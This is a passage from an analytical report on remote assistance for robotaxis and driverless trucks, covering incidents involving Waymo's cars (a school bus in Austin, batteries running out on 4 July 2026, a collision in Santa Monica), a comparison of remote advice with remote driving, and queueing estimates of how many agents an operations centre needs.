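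Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the Austin agent outdated information. Ordinary latency is an unlikely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's 150 ms figure for US staff would apply, and children take much longer than that to board a bus. The agent may have seen a frozen or unclear image, or may simply have made a mistake.

Several companies told Markey's office that a vehicle that cannot reach an agent in time often goes to a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off to the side of the road. The office takes this as evidence that the vehicles depend on remote staff, and points out that the fallback assumes a car can pull off the road without their guidance. A Level 4 vehicle has to be able to stop safely on its own, but in a traffic jam there may be no free space at the roadside.

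The ADS can drive as well without the link as with it, but the car loses the help it would need if something else went wrong. A car on a clear street could therefore reasonably continue to a good parking place, avoiding roads where stopping would be dangerous. Stopping at once would be a poor response, particularly if a network failure affected the whole fleet, as may have happened in Wuhan.

While a car's link is down, the operations centre has only the last position, charge and mode it received from that car. If the link does not return, the centre has to send someone to check on the car.

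### The batteries that ran out on 4 July 2026

A low battery should be one of the easiest limits to report early, because the charge falls over hours, the car can measure it, and the reading fits into an ordinary status message. Even so, several Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco traffic on the evening of 4 July 2026.

More than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. The transport reporter Chinn notes that the show is normally held on a part of the waterfront with better public transport, so traffic from earlier years was a poor guide. The bridge closure also made it harder to leave. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), Mayor Lurie wrote that Waymo's cars were struggling with the growing traffic and crowds even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show,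 some of the cars were stopped in travel lanes, blocking city shuttle buses.

Accounts differ on how many cars were affected. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen, ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens became stranded, and KQED reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show. None of these accounts separates the cars with flat batteries from those that were merely stuck. The local outlet Gazetteer SF describes videos of Waymos in long lines and in a roundabout, and reports that some cars that still had power also made mistakes.

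Waymo said the batteries died while the cars were stuck in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*. This suggests that the charge ran down gradually and that a sudden battery fault was unlikely.

Waymo knew about the event beforehand. Chang (2026) reports in *Executive Director's Report*, a memorandum to the board of San Francisco's county transportation authority, that the company had coordinated with the city and that a geofence was in place to manage traffic. Lautier, in *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*, adds that Waymo had reduced service near the waterfront and had a representative in the city's emergency centre that night.

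It is less clear what the operations centre knew about the batteries. Waymo must track battery levels to send cars to charge, so staff or their software probably had the readings while the links worked. But in its statement to ABC7 San Francisco, the company mentioned only "extreme traffic congestion" that disrupted "several" vehicles. It did not say when the first low-battery alert arrived, or whether anyone tried to send those cars away before the streets filled up.

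The cars' links to the operations centre may also have failed. Many people in the area reported losing mobile phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help and is stuck. A lost connection would explain why some cars did not move, but the report does not establish that any Waymo lost its connection. Even if some did, the operations centre could have estimated each car's remaining charge from its last reading, because a stationary car uses power at a fairly steady rate.

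The time-budget rule suggests a simpler explanation. For a battery, the time to the limit is the remaining charge divided by the power the car is using. The manoeuvre is the drive to a charger or a legal parking place. For example, a hypothetical car has a 75 kWh battery and uses 3 kW, whether it is standing still or moving slowly.

| Time | Charge left | Time until empty | Time needed to get out | Time left for a decision |
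|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 15 kWh (20%) | 5 h | 0.5 h | 4.5 h |
| 9.30 p.m. | 10.5 kWh (14%) | 3.5 h | 1.5 h | 2 h |
| 10.30 p.m. | 7.5 kWh (10%) | 2.5 h | 2.5 h | none |
| 11 p.m. | 6 kWh (8%) | 2 h | 3 h | none |

Between 8 and 10.30 p.m., the time left for a decision falls by four and a half hours. Battery drain accounts for two and a half of those hours and traffic for the other two. An alert set at 10% charge would come at 10.30 p.m., too late for the car to get out before its battery is empty. On an ordinary evening, the same alert would leave about two hours to spare.

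A fixed battery threshold is therefore a poor trigger for a large event. The alert should depend on whether the remaining charge will last until the car can get out, using a time estimate that rises as traffic slows. The fleet's status messages can inform that estimate, since dozens of cars moving at walking pace show that a jam is forming. If Waymo's cars were already struggling before the fireworks began, as Lurie wrote, the company had some warning. Unexpected road closures, which SlashGear lists among the causes, would have made any forecast less accurate, but they are also a reason to leave a larger margin.

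Once the cars were stuck, a message to the operations centre could do little for them, because an agent can suggest a path to a car but cannot create space in a jam or recharge its battery. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of the cars and tow trucks removed others. The trucks had to get through the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) also reports that Waymo employees and local authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to move the vehicles.

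In his letter of 16 July, Lurie asked California to require companies to keep cars from remaining stranded in travel lanes, adjust their operations in real time, share live operational data with cities, and prove through testing that they are ready for major events. With live data, the police could have seen which cars were close to running out and where to send the first tow truck. The data would have helped most early in the evening, while the cars could still leave.

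For Fleet Week in October, the city's transport agency based its limits on place and time rather than battery readings. According to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*, the agency announced that robotaxis could not enter much of the northern waterfront between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, and would provide no rides anywhere in the Presidio, the area near the bridge where many had become stuck in July. There had been a geofence on 4 July too, so a boundary helps only if it covers the streets where traffic will back up as well as those where the crowd gathers.

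## Who decides after a request: advice, approval or remote control

When a request reaches a remote agent in time, the agent may answer with one word, suggest a route or, at Tesla, steer the car. These responses give the agent different amounts of authority over the vehicle. Even a response that formally carries little authority can determine what the vehicle does, as a one-word answer did in Austin in January 2026.

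### Five forms of handoff

The table draws on the companies' letters to Senator Markey and lists the forms of handoff from least human authority to most. The last column follows from who has the information needed to catch a mistake.

| Form | What the agent does | Who drives | Who can veto | Who can notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | Tells the automated driving system (ADS) what something is | ADS | ADS, if its sensors contradict the answer | Often nobody at the time |
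| Choice among options | Picks one of several answers or plans | ADS | ADS | ADS, if the chosen plan is blocked |
| Proposed path | Suggests where to drive | ADS | ADS | ADS for obstacles, the agent for closures and traffic rules |
| Approval | Permits a manoeuvre that the ADS would not make alone | ADS | The agent beforehand, the ADS during the manoeuvre | The same as for a proposed path |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The agent | Software that limits speed or refuses access | Mainly the agent, through delayed video |

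Factual answers and choices overlap in practice. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*, Waymo said its cars often send agents multiple-choice questions. This format makes replies fast and easy to process, but an agent cannot choose an option that the software left out.

When an agent proposes a path, the ADS still works out the steering and speed. Motional's letter gives the example of a car in a congested pick-up area. The agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to reach an outer lane, and the ADS would make them only if the way was clear.

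An approval ranks as a greater intervention than a proposed path because it can lift a restriction, even though the vehicle has already planned the manoeuvre and the agent only has to agree. May Mobility's agents, for example, can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". If a car proposes crossing the centre line to pass a parked van, its sensors can detect oncoming traffic, but the agent has to judge whether it is reasonable to cross there.

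A factual answer from a remote agent has the least authority but is the hardest to check. Hans and Walter explain that in remote assistance the human's input replaces the output of the ADS's perception, the stage that identifies what is around the vehicle. The rest of the system then works as usual. If the agent wrongly identifies an object, the planning stage can produce a plan that would be sensible if the agent were right.

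### A framework for choosing between assistance and remote driving

Hans and Walter's 2025 paper also proposes a way for a company to choose between remote assistance and remote driving. The company lists the situations in its operational design domain (ODD) that the ADS cannot handle alone, then determines which kind of support would resolve each one.

They organise the list by the six layers of PEGASUS, a method for describing driving environments. They apply it to a hypothetical driverless truck that carries goods between depots, mostly on highways.

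| Layer | Example | Support that Hans and Walter prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Several miles without lane markings | Remote driving |
| Traffic infrastructure | Confusing signals; a weigh station | Remote driving to avoid a stop at signals; assistance is enough at a weigh station |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks or a crash scene | Remote driving |
| Moving objects | A car cutting in | Usually neither, because there is no time |
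| Environment | Fog; a storm on the planned route | Remote driving in fog; assistance for changing the route |
| Communications | Patchy network coverage | Assistance |

Advice suits short problems better than long ones. An agent can guide a truck around one obstacle with a single suggestion, but would have to keep making suggestions through several miles of roadworks, whereas a remote driver could drive the truck through them.

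The argument for remote driving is strongest if the driver can take over while the truck is moving. But Hans and Walter leave the question of when this is safe to future research, so the main advantage they claim for remote driving still needs evidence.

If the connection fails while a remote driver is steering a truck through roadworks, the truck has to fall back on the ADS, which needed help because it could not drive there. The truck may then have to stop between the cones. A company would need to establish that the network is reliable along the whole stretch, and that the truck can stop acceptably anywhere on it.

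The framework assumes that assistance begins only after a stop. This is close to Motional's practice, since its vehicles usually get help while stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo, however, told Markey that its cars may request advice even when they can confidently proceed. Such early advice could prevent some of the stops that the framework counts against assistance.

The framework is based on reasoning about one use case rather than on an experiment, and it does not cover legal questions. It also assumes that the ADS recognises when it cannot handle a problem. Neither kind of support would have helped the Waymo cars that entered freeway roadworks without recognising them, because nothing would have triggered a request.

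### Remote control at low speed

Tesla, the exception among the seven companies, describes direct control in its letter as the "final escalation maneuver", which an agent may use after trying every other option. Before that, the agent can change the car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems or give it a new destination.

A remote Tesla agent can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the automated driving system grants access. The car then cannot exceed 10 mph. Tesla's software also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before it accepts commands. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla writes that direct control must begin from a standstill, which is slightly stricter than the 2 mph rule.

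At 10 mph, a car covers 50 m in about 11 seconds. That is enough to clear a junction, but it would be impractical for driving through miles of highway roadworks. Tesla's aim is to move a badly placed car without waiting for field staff or the emergency services, which is sensible when a stopped car is blocking traffic.

The low speed reduces the danger but does not remove it. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian only 20 feet, and a remote driver who could not see underneath the car might also move it with someone trapped there. Before moving a car after a collision, the remote driver would need confirmation that no one is underneath, either from someone at the scene or from a sensor that covers the area around the wheels.

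Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, when Waymo wrote to Markey, it had used the tool only in training.

Whether this counts as remote driving depends on what the ADS does during the movement. If the ADS still monitors for obstacles and can stop the car, the prompt is an unusually detailed instruction. If it only carries out the command, the agent is driving, even at low speed. Waymo's general description of its system supports the first reading, but Waymo does not state this explicitly when describing the tool.

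Tesla did not disclose how often its agents take control, which Markey's office called "especially concerning". Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, believes companies withhold such figures because they would reveal how limited the systems are, according to Futurism. The companies say the figures would help competitors. Both motives are plausible, but publishing the figures would address Cummings's criticism better than any description of the safeguards.

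### A one-word answer in Austin

The clearest public record of a bad reply is the NTSB's preliminary account of the Austin school bus incident.

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, no central divider and a speed limit of 35 mph. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

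The Waymo was travelling towards the bus in the left eastbound through-lane. It was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars going the same way as the bus then passed it in the next lane.

After stopping, the Waymo sent remote assistance a question: was this a school bus with active signals? Another car passed the Waymo on the right before the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them driven by people.

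The ADS had stopped correctly before it asked for help, and the agent's answer then led it to commit a violation. Bad weather and darkness cannot explain the mistake. The four cars that had already passed might have made the agent think the bus was not loading, but the NTSB has not reported what images the agent saw or whether "unclear" was a possible answer. It also has not determined the probable cause.

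The other drivers' behaviour shows that people make this mistake too. But it is less reassuring about remote assistance, because the remote assistant was there to give a better answer than the ADS could produce alone.

### The school bus recall

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses by the time of the Austin incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports had prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October 2025. The agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

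School districts soon reported more cases, with six in Atlanta since May 2025 and 19 in Austin since the start of the school year. In one Austin case, a pupil had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software defect that did not involve a remote agent. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. Software widely deployed in mid-September 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

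Waymo's first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and all the affected cars had received it by 17 November. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The company linked 12 citations and no collisions to the defect.

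The recall report cannot explain every incident. If any of the Atlanta cases happened before mid-September, the new software did not cause it. The November update also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, which suggests that Waymo had found more than one weakness. In January, two months after Waymo had finished the update, the car in Austin moved off after receiving a wrong answer.

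Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when its buses were running. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo believed its software fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The January incident happened during the morning hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid. Two days later, the district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

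Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what a company should have to show before it keeps operating despite documented proof that its cars break a traffic law. He points out that Waymo had options short of a full suspension, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online school bus tracking apps to keep its cars away from the buses. Either would have limited the harm if the software fix was incomplete.

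He also asks how outsiders can trust a company's statement that it has fixed a problem. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that their record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The claims cover different periods, because Peña was describing the updated software and Koopman the record up to early 2026. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a loading bus, for robotaxis and for human drivers on the same streets.

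In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency said most of the incidents occurred after the remedy date. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to find out what caused the later ones.

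Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is better evidence of improvement in Austin than it would be in most cities. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports in Atlanta depend on someone seeing the violation. But the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

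The number of encounters matters as well. If a fleet has met n loading buses, all recorded on camera, without a violation, its true violation rate is probably below about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That limit would be 1 in 1,000 for a hypothetical 3,000 recorded encounters, but 3 in 100 for 100 encounters. Waymo's statement does not give the number of encounters, so readers cannot tell from it how much safer the cars have become.

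Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, taking the cars off the road altogether could cause more injuries than it prevented. The same figure is a weaker argument against keeping them away from school buses for a few hours a day until the fix was shown to work.

### Whether the vehicle can reject a wrong answer

Markey's office reports that all seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances. Six of the companies' letters contain such a statement. Tesla's letter describes checks on remote commands but does not state that the ADS rejects unsafe advice.

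The companies' statements are mostly about advice on movement, which the vehicle can check with its sensors. Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo says it tests every software release to check that its automated driving system rejects unsafe paths.

In Austin the path past the bus was physically clear, so the car could follow a wrong answer without failing any such check. Drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may step out from behind one too late for anyone to brake. Waymo is right that its cars can still brake for a child while passing a bus, but that does not remove the reason for stopping.

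To reject the answer itself, the ADS would need evidence that the signals were active. How much it needs can be calculated. Let p be the probability that the bus is loading, based only on the car's own sensors, and let e be the share of questions that agents get wrong. After an agent answers "No", the probability that the bus is loading anyway is:

P(loading | "No") = pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e))

The next table uses an invented error rate of 2%. The last column assumes that a second agent also answers "No" and that the two agents make mistakes independently.

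| Car's own estimate that the bus is loading | After one "No" | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

If the car's confidence in its own judgement was 99%, it should reject a conflicting answer from the agent, because the agent is more likely to be wrong than the car. The car should accept the answer if its confidence was only 50%, since the agent is probably right.

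However, the car may need to wait even when an answer is probably right. If driving past a loading bus does 1,000 times as much harm as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only if the probability that the bus is loading is below about 0.1%. One "No" is not enough in any row of the table, and two are enough only in the first. In the other rows, the car should wait until the bus leaves or its own sensors provide better evidence that it can go.

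A company could therefore ask for a second opinion only when an answer would let the vehicle proceed. A wrong "Yes" in Austin would have caused a short delay, so it would not have needed checking. The second agent would need fresh images, because two people looking at the same frozen picture are likely to make the same mistake.

The NTSB's account does not include the ADS's level of confidence that the signals were active. According to Waymo's letter, the ADS may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, so it may have had strong evidence that the signals were active and still followed the agent's advice. That would be a flaw in how the ADS weighs advice, and Waymo could correct it in software. If the evidence was weak, the ADS needs to recognise school buses more reliably and follow a stricter rule for when the car may move.

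In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. The calculation supports this view. A 2% error rate may be harmless when assistants check whether a back seat is clean, but far too high when their answers can send a car past children.

### What research on remote drivers shows

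Research on remote operation has concentrated on people who steer. The warning that 300 ms of latency can make remote driving dangerous, which Markey's office cites, comes from a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) reports that much of the research has used untrained participants in simulators or on closed courses. Simulators let researchers repeat the same hazard and change only the delay, which would be dangerous on a public road.

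Hans and colleagues studied 14 trained drivers, aged 23 to 31, in real traffic. The drivers drove cars remotely for 24,221.5 km in Las Vegas between August 2023 and October 2024. Each sat at a station with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. They drove only in daylight and without rain, on streets with a good connection and speed limits of up to 35 mph.

The researchers recorded speed and harsh movements, such as braking at more than 2.5 m/s². Average speed rose over a driver's first 300 km and levelled off after about 400 km, at 21 to 25 km/h. Abrupt steering, braking and acceleration became less common over roughly the first 600 km. So even experienced, licensed drivers need a lot of practice to drive smoothly from a distance. The margins of error are wide because the study had 14 drivers, and a few unusual trips could have shifted the averages.

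A second part of the study compared two ways of preparing drivers for the area. One group studied the area's road sections in detail, including worst-case situations, while the other practised typical scenarios. Each group drove just over 1,100 km.

| | Detailed training | Scenario-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Average deceleration in braking events | 2.89 m/s² | 3.08 m/s² |
| Variation (standard deviation) | 0.64 m/s² | 0.96 m/s² |
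| Share of distance by drivers with over 500 km of experience | 77% | 9% |

The group with detailed training braked less often and more gently, and Hans and colleagues conclude that this training works better. But the last row, calculated from distances in the paper, shows that this group was also far more experienced, and the first part of the study found that experience reduces harsh braking. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that experience may explain part of the difference, but it could explain most of it.

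The study is encouraging for remote driving on slow city streets, but its results do not extend to highway roadworks, where Hans and Walter prefer remote driving in their framework. It also does not test a sudden handoff, because a person was driving throughout. Someone who takes over a moving truck has to understand the scene before touching the controls, and the time this takes could determine whether such takeovers are practical. All the data came from Vay, Hans's employer.

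None of this measures how well people give advice. An agent who drives badly through a video link might answer questions well, and a skilled remote driver might overlook a stop arm in a small or blurred image. Unlike the drivers in Las Vegas, agents who advise also have the problem of moving to another vehicle, perhaps in another city, after each question.

A useful experiment on remote advice would show agents recorded scenes with known answers, vary the image quality and the time available, and count the mistakes. Waymo already has most of what this requires, because it trains agents on recordings of real events and assesses their work by correctness and handling time. It could therefore publish how often agents answer each type of question wrongly without revealing how often its cars request help.

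### Licences, training and agents overseas

There is no common standard for the people who give these answers. The table summarises what the companies told Markey's office.

| Company | Driving licence | Training | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence and five years of driving history | Coursework, shadowing and hands-on practice | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | US licence | Course and simulations, then supervised work with live vehicles | 7 hours 45 minutes |
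| Motional | US licence, with a few exceptions for physical disability | About 60 days | – |
| Nuro | US licence and clean record | Structured qualification programme | – |
| Tesla | US licence held for at least three years | Classroom and behind the wheel, then simulated cases | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | Valid licence, which for agents in the Philippines is a Philippine one | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months | About 9 hours |
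| Zoox | Valid licence | Follows California DMV rules and SAE recommendations | – |

Working conditions differ as much as training. May Mobility's agents get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts, by day or night, with lunch and other breaks. That is a long time to stay ready for an unusual road closure, but Aurora has a fatigue programme and lets staff report tiredness without penalty.

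Speed can also conflict with accuracy. Motional's performance measures include the time taken to resolve a request, and Waymo's include handling time. A quick answer clears the road sooner, but an agent under pressure to be fast may not look carefully at a school bus. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This protects the next vehicle the agent would have helped, but it could make agents reluctant to report their own errors.

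Markey's office objects most strongly to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. It argues that a foreign licence does not show that someone knows American traffic rules. Waymo answers that these agents learn the local rules, must have good English and a clean driving record, and do not handle the most complex cases. All of Waymo's agents take tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance.

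Knowledge of local rules matters when an agent has to judge whether a car may cross a line or enter a closed street. But in the Austin case, an agent in Michigan misread the bus's signals in an image. A licence test would have done little to prevent that mistake, which did not involve Texas law. One case cannot show that agents in the Philippines are as accurate as those in the United States, because that would require error rates for each centre.

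The incident also shows a weakness in sorting requests by complexity. A yes-or-no question about a school bus is simple, but a wrong answer could put a child at risk, so it would make sense to treat the question with as much care as a complex emergency.

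## Escalation when answers are late or many vehicles ask at once

A remote agent can answer a vehicle's questions but cannot change a tyre, treat an injured pedestrian or clear a junction full of stopped cars. The agent has to pass such cases to people with more authority or with physical access to the vehicle. This escalation can take a few minutes when one car is in trouble, but when hundreds of cars need help in the same hour, they all depend on the same small group of people.

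### From a remote agent to a halt in service

| Step | What it adds | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote agent | Information, advice or approval, often within seconds | Needs a working link and a free agent |
| Specialist incident team | Experience with collisions, police and towing | Few senior staff |
| Field staff | Someone who can move, repair or tow the car | Travel time, often through the same traffic jam |
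| Emergency services | Medical care, firefighting and traffic control | Other emergencies |
| Suspension of service | No new trips, and fewer cars on the road | Riders need another way home, and cars need somewhere to park |

At Waymo, the hardest cases go to the Event Response Team. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its agents also have instructions to escalate a case if latency becomes significant.

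Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer in Austin moved a Waymo by hand. He needed about 30 seconds to get into the front seat and nearly another minute, while communicating with Waymo, to disengage the automated driving system (ADS) and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes, but it occupied an officer during an emergency.

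Waymo tells passengers on its help page that if a flat tyre, a mechanical problem or a collision stops their ride, it will contact them immediately and send someone. It tells them to stay in their seats with their belts on and not to touch the steering wheel or pedals. The wait depends on the traffic. On 4 July 2026, crews needed three to four hours to remove some of the cars stranded in San Francisco.

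People on the street can also start an escalation. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo so that it contacts support, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site. GSMinfo was summarising an investigation by the American magazine Fast Company, which examined hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. In the same summary, George Mason University professor Missy Cummings says such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve.

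### The collision in Santa Monica

A serious event can skip several escalation steps. At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the cars and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

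A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the self-driving car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The agency has not yet determined the probable cause of the collision.

The agent was right to call for help before moving the car. A Cruise robotaxi moved first in 2023, pulling over by itself after a collision and dragging a woman who was underneath it. In Santa Monica the girl had already walked away, so directing the car to the kerb cleared the lane at little risk.

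The sequence in Santa Monica does not quite match Waymo's description of its design. Waymo wrote in its letter that after a collision an alert should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, and that the ADS is designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". In Santa Monica the car stopped in its lane, and the NTSB mentions no move to the kerb until the agent gave directions. Staying put was a good decision if the ADS chose to do so, but if it would normally have pulled over without waiting for anyone, the design carries some of the danger that the Cruise collision exposed.

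### Riders who fall asleep

An operator is right to call 911 after a child has been hit, but can also call too readily. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar's late-night ride home. He remembers soft music, and then Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK.

A rider who does not reply may be asleep, drunk or unconscious, and staff in an operations centre can only speak to them, whereas a taxi driver could shake them awake. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one unresponsive rider in 200 is seriously ill. An operator that calls 911 every time will send, on average, 199 crews to riders who are not seriously ill for each one it sends to a rider who is. As with an oversensitive monitor, the operator has to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, but here each false alarm also takes a fire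 crew away from other calls.

Staff could first try simpler checks, such as turning on the cabin lights, playing a loud sound or ringing the rider's phone. These would take a minute or two, which matters if the rider has stopped breathing, so staff should skip them when there is any other sign of illness. At Motional, the agents who assist the car have no access to cabin cameras or audio, so a colleague would have to deal with the rider.

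### How many agents there are

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The actual load per agent is uncertain because the 70 include the Event Response Team and some of the vehicles are parked or charging at any moment.

The fleet has grown since then. Waymo was in 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and its recalls in November covered 4,488 vehicles. If the number of agents had stayed at 70, each would now have 64 cars. But Waymo says requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved and that it will adjust staffing accordingly, so a higher ratio would not by itself show that it has too few agents.

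All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars need help. Waymo forecasts requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but treats the numbers as trade secrets.

Waymo's published figures do at least give an upper limit on the time agents can spend on each trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week between them, and in February the cars were making more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Even if no agent ever paused, they could spend at most about 1.8 minutes per trip on average. That is too little time to steer the cars remotely for most of a journey, but enough to answer several short questions per trip.

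### Models of how many people a centre needs

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how many remote operators a centre needs. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) applied it to look-ahead assistance in *Beyond Safety Drivers*. A car approaching an uncertain situation sends its state to the centre. Software there simulates several ways the scene could develop, and a different operator decides what the car should do in each. The car receives the answers before it arrives and uses the one that matches what happens.

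One car's request therefore creates a batch of jobs. Bigger batches are safer because they cover more of what might happen next, or because several people answer the same question, but they need more staff. Daw and colleagues proved that when the batch size and the number of operators grow together, the queue behaves like the water level in a reservoir, which jumps with each downpour and drains in between. They used this to calculate the probability that the work exceeds the centre's capacity, and from that the number of operators needed. They concluded that remote centres are substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

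A small example with invented numbers shows why batches matter. Suppose that a centre has 25 jobs in progress on average. If jobs arrive singly and at random, the standard deviation is 5, so 40 operators are enough for a peak three standard deviations above the average. If the same jobs arrive in batches of ten and answer times vary exponentially, the standard deviation is:

√(25 × (10 + 1)/2) ≈ 11.7

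The centre then needs about 60 operators for the same average workload. Requests from a line of cars at one closed road would have a similar effect.

Daw and colleagues' model allows the arrival rate to change over time and arrivals to be correlated, so a company could include a power cut in it. But the result would be only as good as the company's guess at how many requests a power cut causes.

*Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) applies the principles of air traffic control to driverless vehicles. Controllers can limit how many aircraft enter a busy sector. Similarly, Zoox monitors how busy its agents are in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more agents or transfers work to another centre.

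Remote driving requires far more staff than remote advice. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that one remote driver for every two simulated trucks kept the average wait below 20 minutes. In February, Waymo had about 20 times as many vehicles per agent. The comparison is rough because the simulated drivers can change trucks only between trips, whereas Waymo's agents are free again within seconds or minutes.

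One person may also be able to handle several requests at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide vehicles through roadworks, found this feasible within limits. Its data came from alert, rested operators, so the finding may not hold late in a shift. The paper suggests that the limit depends on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable.

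At any of these ratios, there would be too few operators in an emergency that affected every vehicle. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares 147,000 simultaneous requests with 19,072 remote drivers in the United States, or almost eight vehicles per driver. It also notes that no jurisdiction requires one operator per vehicle, and that companies have little reason to choose that ratio because it would save them hardly any money.

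### A queue during a power cut

Suppose an operator has 3,000 cars and 70 agents, and each agent can answer one request a minute. The request rates here are invented. On an ordinary day each car sends a request every two hours, so 25 arrive each minute. About 25 agents are busy and nobody waits.

A power cut then makes 1,000 of the cars send a request after every ten minutes of driving, while the other 2,000 send requests at the same rate as before. The agents would have to answer about 107 requests a minute to keep up, but they can answer only 70.

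Let T be the time in minutes between a request and its answer, and suppose that cars stand still while they wait. An affected car drives for 10 minutes and stops for T, so it sends one request every 10 + T minutes. The queue settles when requests arrive as fast as the agents can answer them:

1000/(10 + T) + 2000/(120 + T) = 70

Solving gives T ≈ 8.4 minutes, of which the agent works for only one. At any moment, 456 of the 1,000 affected cars are stopped.

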